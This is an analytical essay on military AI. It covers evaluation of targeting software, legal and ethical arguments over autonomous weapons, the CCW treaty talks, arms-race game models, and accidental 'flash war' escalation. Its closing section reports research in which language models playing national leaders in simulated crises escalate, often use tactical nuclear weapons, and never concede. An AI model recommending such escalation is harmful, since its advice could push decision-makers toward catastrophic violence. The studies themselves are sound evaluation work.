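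### Why one test is not enough

Restoring the office's old staff would not solve the problem by itself, because the office's methods suit weapons that stay the same. A missile that passes its trials this year will behave much the same next year. Language models handle many different tasks, and their makers replace them every few months. A model that summarises reports well may still rank targets badly, and an update that makes it better at one task can make it worse at another. If a supplier releases a version every three months and approval takes twelve to eighteen months, the approved version is four to six releases old.

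Each new version of a model requires many new tests. Suppose a model handles n test cases without an error, and the cases resemble those it will meet in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when p is close to 3/n, so testers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. They need 300 flawless cases to show an error rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 to show one below 0.1 percent. When the supplier changes the model, testers have to start the count again, because nobody knows in advance which answers the update has altered.

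Kane and Chaudhry therefore want testers to repeat their trials with every version of a model. Most of the labour goes into collecting the cases and establishing the right answers, and a computer can then run each new version through them quickly. The testers must keep the cases from suppliers, who could otherwise train a model to pass. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar civilian project, in which the US standards agency grades models on exclusive data.

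The results also have to be specific to the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made things up in answer to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and task. These are quiz questions, so the figures do not predict how a model will behave in a targeting cell, but so wide a range is a good reason not to assume that a leading model is reliable. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the Pentagon's standard scale of technological maturity misses factors specific to AI, and proposes a separate scale for reliability and safety.

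### Security approval and evaluation

The proposal in Kane and Chaudhry's article most likely to appeal to Hegseth is to make provisional security approval the default for models that change often. The review for authority to operate determines whether software endangers the network. A secure program can still mistake a bus for a missile launcher, so capability evaluation separately tests whether the software does its job.

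Continuous monitoring can remove much of the wait for security approval. Security staff can approve the way a supplier builds and releases software, scan each new version automatically, and watch the network for problems, instead of spending a year examining one frozen version. If something goes wrong, they withdraw permission. This may be safer than the old method because it examines the version people are using.

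The same approach is hard to apply to capability, because an intruder often leaves traces that a monitoring program can detect, but a wrong label on a truck looks exactly like a right one in the system's records. Kane and Chaudhry would therefore keep evaluation as a separate and independent check however fast accreditation becomes. They write that a model "has no business in a targeting cell" if it has never shown its accuracy against human analysts.

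The Pentagon has since moved closer to what Kane and Chaudhry ask for. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that a new instruction, which took effect on 8 September, requires military organisations to verify that an AI tool meets performance benchmarks before deploying it and to keep monitoring those benchmarks in operation. But the organisation that wants the tool also decides whether it has passed, so the testing lacks the independence that Kane and Chaudhry want.

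### Maven's last public score

In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry, who cite the result, say the comparison used classified operational data. To score the analysts, the corps must have had an answer key more accurate than they were.

The figures are more than two years old, and as of August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry knew of no newer public ones. Maven's developers have since changed the software, notably by adding a language model. People check Maven's labels, and a label is only one part of the evidence for a strike, so the figures do not mean that 40 percent of the strikes in Iran hit the wrong thing. Maven may also perform worse in war than its score, because an enemy hides and deceives. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that exercises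 can overstate readiness for this reason. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon has no independent benchmark that would show whether the gap has closed.

A newer accuracy figure would be of little use unless it separated the kinds of error. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are rocket launchers and the rest are trucks, software that recognises 90 percent of each is 90 percent accurate. It will find 90 launchers but also label 90 trucks as launchers, so half of its launcher labels are wrong. A commander needs to know the share of launcher labels that are wrong, which rises as launchers become rarer.

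The U.S. Congress has ordered work that could produce such numbers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to set up a team by 1 June 2026 to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due a year later, and the Pentagon must use it to assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Even if the Pentagon meets that deadline, it would finish the assessments more than a year and a half after the 38-day campaign in Iran.

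*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) also required a task force by 1 April 2026 on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out models without affecting live systems. Kane and Chaudhry call this a testing sandbox, but the act gives at least as much weight to training and experimentation. The third body they name, a governance group to assign responsibility for AI oversight, is probably the AI Futures Steering Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the committee's main task as shaping strategy for advanced AI. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines and established none of the bodies. The lack of an assessment team is the most serious failure because the framework and the 2028 assessments depend on it.

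### Field use as a test

Advocates of speed reply that the Pentagon designed its tests for slow hardware, and that they keep useful software from the people who need it. GAO partly agrees. In December 2025 it found that Pentagon policies covering most weapons spending largely lacked two good practices: involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a design changes. Testing that starts late is more likely to delay a program, because faults are expensive to fix by then.

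Steckler's history of the Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, is a good example for them. The Navy ordered it in 2012 to meet an urgent need and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. By 2024 the Navy had decided to get rid of it. Yet even after all that testing, accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, so it is hard to say the Navy should simply have cleared it earlier. Haste can also cause delay. The missile defence system THAAD failed tests for years in the 1990s, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame.

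Ukraine is a better model for those who want to field systems faster. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A test range cannot reproduce an enemy who changes tactics every week. Kreps describes how developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, updated it while units were using it in combat and delivered improvements in days.

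The Pentagon fielded the American Switchblade drone fairly quickly under its Replicator plan, but limited initial testing had left it unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine, where it performed poorly. Supporters of faster fielding can argue that combat exposed a weakness the tests had missed. Supporters of testing first can answer that jamming was a known danger, and that a better trial would have exposed the weakness before soldiers depended on the drone.

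In both accounts, the users found out about the failure. When a jammer cuts the link, the pilot sees the picture disappear, knows roughly why, and can tell the manufacturer that day. The only loss may be one cheap aircraft. Under these conditions, field use is a good test, often better than a trial at home.

Developers get much poorer feedback on software that recommends targets. If a bomb hits the disused community centre, sensors can confirm that the building is gone, but not that it held rockets. A second explosion would suggest that it did, but the absence of one proves little, and somebody would have to search the rubble in enemy territory to be sure. Usually nobody does, so "rocket store" remains in the records as a correct identification. If developers later train the software on those records, they teach it to repeat any mistakes in them. If the software overlooks rockets in another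 building, they likewise won't find out until someone fires them.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and that investigators identify only five of those errors. The recorded error rate would be 0.5 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. If an update doubled the true rate, commanders would learn of only five more mistakes, which they could easily attribute to bad luck or heavier fighting.

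The mistakes that come to light are also unrepresentative. An American strike on a school in Iran in 2026 killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and drew worldwide attention. A strike on a house that killed three men of military age might never attract an investigation. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error, so even the school strike offers no simple lesson about software.

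A trial before fielding avoids this problem because the testers can choose scenes whose contents they already know. They can park a launcher under a net or use images whose contents several independent sources have confirmed. The forces can also learn from operations without striking anything, by running a new version of the software silently on live sensor data and comparing its labels with those of analysts who have not seen the software's labels. This would be quick, and the enemy in the pictures would be real. But analysts also make mistakes, so where they and the software disagreed, someone would still have to find out which was right.

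All of these methods depend on records. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to carry the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. Without the version number, a unit that discovers a bad strike in June cannot tell whether the supplier fixed the fault in May or introduced it then. The September instruction has a narrower requirement, to keep records of the models used to write or test software. A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal year 2027 lists a program for reporting AI incidents alongside a framework for deploying models rapidly. Incident reports would help most with failures that the user notices, like the Switchblade's.

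## The case for keeping decisions to use force with people

Supporters of meaningful human control think that some decisions to use force should stay with people even if tests show that machines make them faster and more accurately. They make three arguments, often together. The legal argument is that the laws of war call for judgments about particular situations that only people can make. The argument from responsibility is that somebody must be answerable for a killing. The argument from dignity is that a calculation should never settle whether a person dies. These arguments rest on different facts, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

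### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, and in May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. Other autonomous weapons would stay lawful, with limits on what they may attack, how long and how widely they may operate, and whether civilians may be nearby. A person would have to supervise them and be able to shut them down.

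Meaningful human control, in this version, allows some weapons to fire without a person approving every shot. In an advocacy paper for governments, ICRC (2026) wrote that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". A warship could keep its Phalanx gun, but a drone that searches for infantry would be illegal even if it never made a mistake.

### Judging a strike before it has a target

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal argument in most detail. An officer who orders an ordinary air strike chooses a target and can assess it, whereas one who activates an autonomous weapon chooses an area, a period and a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle. Whatever matches the profile triggers a strike, and the officer does not know in advance what that will be, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that the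 officer must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every strike it might make would be lawful.

An officer can tell hours in advance that some targets will still be military objectives. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature, and that will still be true six hours later. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and a similar truck on the same road may be carrying families away from the fighting. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

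People are harder to classify, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded too badly to fight. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. The white flag is also ambiguous. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

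Proportionality raises the same problem, since the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on the time and place of the strike. The duty to take precautions raises it too, because it includes cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and no one can do that if the weapon acts too fast for a person to intervene. In the ICRC's view, the weapon's speed does not excuse a failure to perform this duty. If a force could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets a person stop the attack, the law may require it to do so.

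Part of this argument is about technology and may not last. The ICRC assumes a weapon that compares sensor readings with a generalised profile. Current AI models can describe what is happening in a scene, and a later weapon may recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened soldier does. The other part is about who has the legal duty to take precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean human beings, however good the machines become. That reading is sound, but it supports less than campaigners sometimes suggest. A commander who studies an empty stretch of sea, sets tight limits and activates a weapon for an hour has made a human judgment about that attack. The ICRC's reading therefore supports limits on time, place and target, but does not require someone to approve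 each shot.

### A hundred lawful strikes

The law can also permit great harm even when people judge every strike correctly. In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Army's academy at West Point, points out that commanders assess proportionality one strike at a time. Each new lawful target is another occasion on which some civilian deaths may be acceptable, so software that finds more targets can raise total deaths without anyone breaking the rule.

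Suppose a force finds ten lawful targets a week. It expects each strike to kill two civilians, and each time it judges this proportionate to the military advantage. Twenty civilians die every week. If software finds a hundred such targets a week, the same judgment leads to 200 deaths. If better weapons also halve the deaths per strike, 100 civilians die, five times the original number. To keep the total at twenty, the average deaths per strike would have to fall from 2 to 0.2.

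Sullivan's real-world example is Israel's war in Gaza, where AI tools increased the number of targets the armed forces identified from 50 a year to 100 a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, though not all of the targets identified were necessarily struck. Outsiders don't know how accurate the tools were, but Sullivan's argument doesn't depend on their accuracy because he assumes that every target was lawful.

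The hundredth rocket store on a list usually matters less than the first, so a conscientious commander should accept fewer civilian deaths for it. How much this limits the total depends on whether staff reassess the value of each target, and a force that processes a hundred a day has little time to do so. Many states, including the United States and Britain, also say that military advantage must be judged for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a single objective. If three radars cover the same gap in an air defence, destroying one achieves little unless the other two are destroyed as well, so a planner may value each strike as part of the set. But the ICRC insists that an attack as a whole is a finite event with defined limits. A months-long campaign is not one attack, and the proportionality rule does not require anyone to count the total civilian deaths it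 causes.

A faster campaign might also end sooner. In the example, ten weeks at 20 deaths a week and one week at 200 come to the same total, so the death toll depends heavily on whether faster targeting shortens wars.

Sullivan's point is a problem for supporters of human control as well as for their opponents, because a person who checks each of the hundred strikes and applies the law perfectly will still approve them all. Reducing the total requires a limit on strikes or deaths across the whole operation. The ICRC proposes limiting how many strikes an autonomous weapon may make in one operation, but its paper does not cover software that only recommends targets, which is what Israel used. Sullivan would extend legal duties to design and development, and strengthen the reviews done before a force uses a system.

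### Someone to answer for it

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was close, the platoon's snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the platoon fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility".

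Ramos now argues against letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. "AI computes; it does not judge," as Ramos puts it. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake in 2009, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea. The firefight is poor evidence that people judge better than machines, because an experienced officer with every advantage judged wrongly. It is better evidence for the value of responsibility, because Ramos could explain what the platoon had seen and why the order seemed right, and the commander knew whom to ask.

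The best-known version of the argument from responsibility is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that if a fully autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned buyers that it would sometimes err, the commander did not choose the victims and could not have predicted the weapon's choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense. He concludes that it is wrong to fight with such a weapon. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) adds the practical concern that a force without accountability will be less restrained, because accountability deters people from doing harm.

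Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argued that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons would. We do not usually think building bridges is wrong just because a sound one may occasionally collapse with no one to blame. Simpson and Müller concluded that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

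The law closes much of the responsibility gap that Sparrow described. On the ICRC's reading, a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do may not lawfully activate it, and is answerable for doing so. The gap remains for the rare errors of a well-tested weapon used within proper limits. Perhaps nobody is guilty of such an error, but the same is true of many honest mistakes by soldiers, and a government can still investigate, explain and compensate. The argument from responsibility therefore makes a good case for requiring predictable weapons, full records and a named officer responsible for each activation, but a weaker case for a complete ban.

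### Death by calculation

The argument from dignity applies even when an autonomous weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier, strikes lawfully and has a general who will answer for the result. In that case, the legal argument and the argument from responsibility give little reason to object. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A soldier who sees an enemy can recognise a fellow human being, which the weapon cannot do, and may decide not to shoot even where the law would allow it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" in a joint appeal reproduced in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument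 on autonomous weapons systems*.

Amanda Sharkey, who also has serious doubts about these weapons, examined the dignity argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She found that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so, and advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. An artillery crew that shells map coordinates 20 kilometres away, for example, never sees the people it kills and has no chance to show them mercy. The crew does choose to fire at those people, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone over an enemy trench makes a similar choice.

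The argument also applies to more systems than its supporters' proposals cover. In the Airwars story, a hurried analyst confirmed the software's rating of a phone's owner as an enemy fighter. If it is degrading to be killed because of a score, it is not much less degrading when an analyst has clicked to confirm that score. Yet the ICRC's proposed ban would cover a drone that selected that person itself, but not the scoring system. Dignity is the only one of the three grounds that would still apply to a perfect machine, and it is also the one that people who agree about all the facts can most easily disagree on.

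### Tired soldiers, precise machines and slow defences

People make mistakes in war, often because they are exhausted or afraid. Sullivan cites military researchers who attributed about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. Zampaglione and colleagues note that even drone pilots far from the battlefield react more slowly and make more errors because of fatigue and overload. These findings are a good reply to the legal argument where it assumes that people are better at telling soldiers from civilians. They do not answer the argument from dignity, or the argument from responsibility, since an exhausted soldier can still answer for a mistake. They also do not show that machines would do better. The researchers' figure is the share of harmful incidents that began with a misidentification, not the rate at which people misidentify, and human analysts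 did much better than the software in Maven's last public test.

A more ambitious reply is that precise machines might spare civilians. Suppose that human crews kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes and an autonomous weapon would kill four. The duty to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons, which the ICRC cites in favour of human intervention, would then seem to favour the machine. The reply is also a strong challenge to the argument from dignity, because anyone who still insists on human crews must explain why the manner of an enemy soldier's death matters more than the lives of the six civilians the machine would have spared. The argument from responsibility is largely unaffected, since someone must still answer for the four deaths. The benefit to civilians also shrinks if the force strikes more often, and disappears at two and a half times as many strikes.

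Advocates of speed add that the crew of a ship under missile attack may die waiting for an officer to approve its defence. This is a decisive objection to a rule that a person must approve every shot, but it has little force against the ICRC, which already accepts supervised weapons that shoot down missiles. The target of such a weapon is an object, so the argument from dignity does not apply, and the officer who switched the weapon on can be held responsible for its use.

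The reply is stronger on land. A small garrison facing a night assault might survive only if its guns selected the attackers on their own. In that case, the ICRC's ban would lead to defenders' deaths, and its supporters have to accept that. They can respond that the guns might also kill attackers who are wounded or trying to surrender. This repeats the legal argument, which depends on the claim that the guns cannot distinguish these people from attackers who are still fighting.

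### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can veto a decision. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric asked them to conclude a new treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Soon afterwards 152 states voted for a resolution on the subject in the UN General Assembly, which has no such veto.

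A group of governmental experts did the detailed work under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, who kept a draft that changed as the talks went on. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) calls the statement a highlight of a week that delegates otherwise spent on technical debates, including one over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". That phrase falls somewhere between meaningful human control and the American standard of appropriate human judgment.

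By July 2026 the draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, listed practical measures for exercising it, and required tests in realistic and varied conditions. A March version had stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed on behalf of a coalition of campaign groups. But the July draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included a rule restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for both the ban and the rule, while urging states to start negotiating on the existing text.

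The experts adopted a report by consensus in early September. The Dutch government called it an important step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down and blames those two countries. Løvold is a critic of the outcome but also gives the fullest account of the convention's review conference, which followed in November.

Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states in favour, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding treaty. The United States preferred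 voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests.

The majority made concessions throughout the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

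Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", given that consensus ruled out anything more. The result commits the states to producing a text, but it misses the 2026 target, and Russia or the United States can still block a binding version. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Within two weeks, its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), which again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

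Løvold thinks states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Landmines are a precedent, since the ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. The convention's members restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996. Most states found this inadequate, and in 1997 they agreed on a separate treaty banning mines that target people. The number of victims has since fallen greatly, although some military powers have refused to give up the weapons. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind most of the world's governments without binding the United States or Russia.

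## The case for limiting the competition itself

Advocates of restraint between states accept that an army may gain an advantage by removing human review while its rival keeps it. But they argue that the rival can then do the same, leaving neither side ahead and both at risk of accidents that review would have prevented. No government can solve this problem by being careful on its own, so these advocates want rivals to agree to limits.

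American officials have described the pressure themselves. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Bob Work, who was deputy secretary of defense in 2016. Work said the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete.

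### Two states and one choice

A simple game shows how sensible choices can produce a bad result. Two rival states each choose whether to keep or remove human review of strikes. The payoffs are invented numbers that stand for each state's security. A state that removes review also suffers accidents, with an expected loss of L. The table gives one state's payoff, and its rival faces the same table.

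| | Rival keeps review | Rival removes review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep review | 3 | 1 |
| Remove review | 4 − L | 2 − L |

The leader who decides whether to remove review may count only a share s of the loss L, because the rest falls on soldiers, civilians or a later government. If the rival keeps review, removing it is worth 4 − sL to that leader and keeping it is worth 3. If the rival removes review, the values are 2 − sL and 1. Removal therefore looks better whenever sL is below 1, whatever the rival does.

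Suppose a state loses L = 2 by removing review, but its leader counts only a share s = 0.25 of that loss. Each leader then counts a loss of only 0.5, so both remove review, and each state ends up with 0 when both could have had 3. If s = 1, the leaders count the whole loss. Removing review is then worth 2 rather than 3 if the other state keeps it, and 0 rather than 1 if the other state removes it, so both leaders keep review.

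Making leaders answer for accidents can therefore end the race without a treaty, but only if accidents do enough damage. If engineers cut L to 0.5, even a leader who counts all of that loss does better by removing review, getting 3.5 instead of 3 if the other state keeps review and 1.5 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Both leaders then remove it, and each gets 1.5, less than the 3 each got when the machines were too dangerous for either leader to use without review. Better testing alone would not end this race, and only an agreement would get both states back to 3.

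The table assumes that two automated forces are worse off than two cautious ones even if nothing goes wrong (2 against 3), perhaps because leaders have less time to think in a crisis. Advocates of speed who believe that automation makes wars shorter and strikes more precise might change the 2 to a 4, and the dilemma would then disappear for small values of L.

The game also leaves out much of what real governments face. They can keep review for attacks on buildings and drop it for incoming missiles. One side's accidents may hit the other, but the table counts them only against the side that caused them. Most importantly, rivals face each other for years. With L = 2 and s = 0.25, a leader who breaks a mutual arrangement gains 0.5 in the first year, then loses 1.5 in every later year if the rival responds in kind. Even a selfish leader might therefore hold back. But a leader who hides the breach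 for ten years gains 5, so restraint depends on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating.

### More competitors and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. They say the model can also apply to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

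Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

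Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster when it would have won anyway. If nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en) for n teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

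With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information usually raises the risk in this model. A team that knows it is weak will skimp on safety to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will skimp to stay ahead. Extra teams generally raise the risk too, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. At µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams skimp and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

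These percentages do not apply to armies. Military competition has no single finishing line, and a faulty drone does not normally ruin every country at once. The effect of adding competitors is still a reason to worry about a competition that includes Russia, Israel, Ukraine and others as well as the United States and China. The result about information does not necessarily count against arms control, even though inspectors tell rivals about each other. The teams in the model learn about each other's capability, whereas inspectors could confirm that a rival has kept its safety checks. A cautious government needs that information, and the model does not cover its effect.

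### How automated forces could start a war

Altmann and Sauer distinguish two kinds of instability. In an arms race, each side builds more weapons in response to the other's new ones. In an unstable crisis, the weapons give leaders a reason to attack quickly, before they have reliable information. Missiles with several warheads had this effect during the Cold War because they made each side more afraid of a first strike. That fear increased the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

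Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, has made a similar argument about automation in conventional war. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he said that fighting at machine speed can make a country win faster but also lose faster. A government that fears losing within hours has a reason to strike first, or to give its machines more authority before the crisis starts. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* introduces a talk in which he developed the argument, covering arms races, crises and escalation in wars already under way.

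War could also begin without any leader choosing it. For example, two fleets of uncrewed patrol boats might face each other in a disputed strait, with each boat set to fire back automatically at the source of incoming fire, as Altmann and Sauer say some defensive systems already do. If one boat's sensors register a reflection as a missile launch, that boat fires. The opposing boat detects a real attack and fires back, and the boats near it join in. If each reply takes five seconds, the fleets fire 24 replies in the two minutes an officer might need to approve one strike.

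The first shot was a mistake, but every later one followed the rules of the navy that fired it. Testers might have approved either fleet, because neither navy can run trials against the other's secret software. Analysts call this kind of escalation a flash war, after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that Paul Scharre, an American expert on autonomous weapons, is among those who have warned of algorithms outpacing human deliberation.

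Even rare false alarms can matter. If each boat has one false alarm every 10,000 hours, a hundred boats will have about seven during a thirty-day standoff. If officers had to confirm each alarm and caught nine out of ten false ones, the expected number of mistaken shots would fall from about seven to 0.7.

The best-known case of a human reviewer catching a false alarm came in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) fears that a future officer may trust AI too much to do the same. Developers would also have to train an AI early-warning system on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones.

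But people can also cause such accidents. Kreps cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that its Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. A human check reduces the risk of accidental war only if the person has enough time and training to question what the screen shows.

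### Language models in simulated crises

Because a language model's advice could influence leaders in a real crisis, researchers have asked such models to play national leaders in simulated ones.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which eight copies of a model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. In the neutral scenario, which had no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26, and about 0.2 percent of its actions were nuclear strikes. GPT-4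 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear strike, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose one about 7 percent of the time.

Those models are long out of date. Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield. Players never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly they were losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

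GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the time. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Payne also built in accidents. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only the player affected knew. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent action that the program then escalated. As in the strait, the opponent saw an attack and could not know that it was partly an accident.

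The 95 percent figure reflects the design of the game as much as the behavior of the models. In Payne's scenarios, players risked losing territory or their regime, and some were told that their chance might not come again. Every game had a winner, which gave a losing player little reason to concede. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites earlier research in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China crisis.

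A much larger study found lower rates. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, proliferation and arms control, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and a strike in less than 2 percent. Two of the five options were nuclear, so choosing at random would have given 40 percent.

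Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games of about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The pressure in Payne's scenarios and the players' reactions to each other could explain much of the rest.

The models in the larger study were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent of them, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) also found that some models recommended a strike far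 less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

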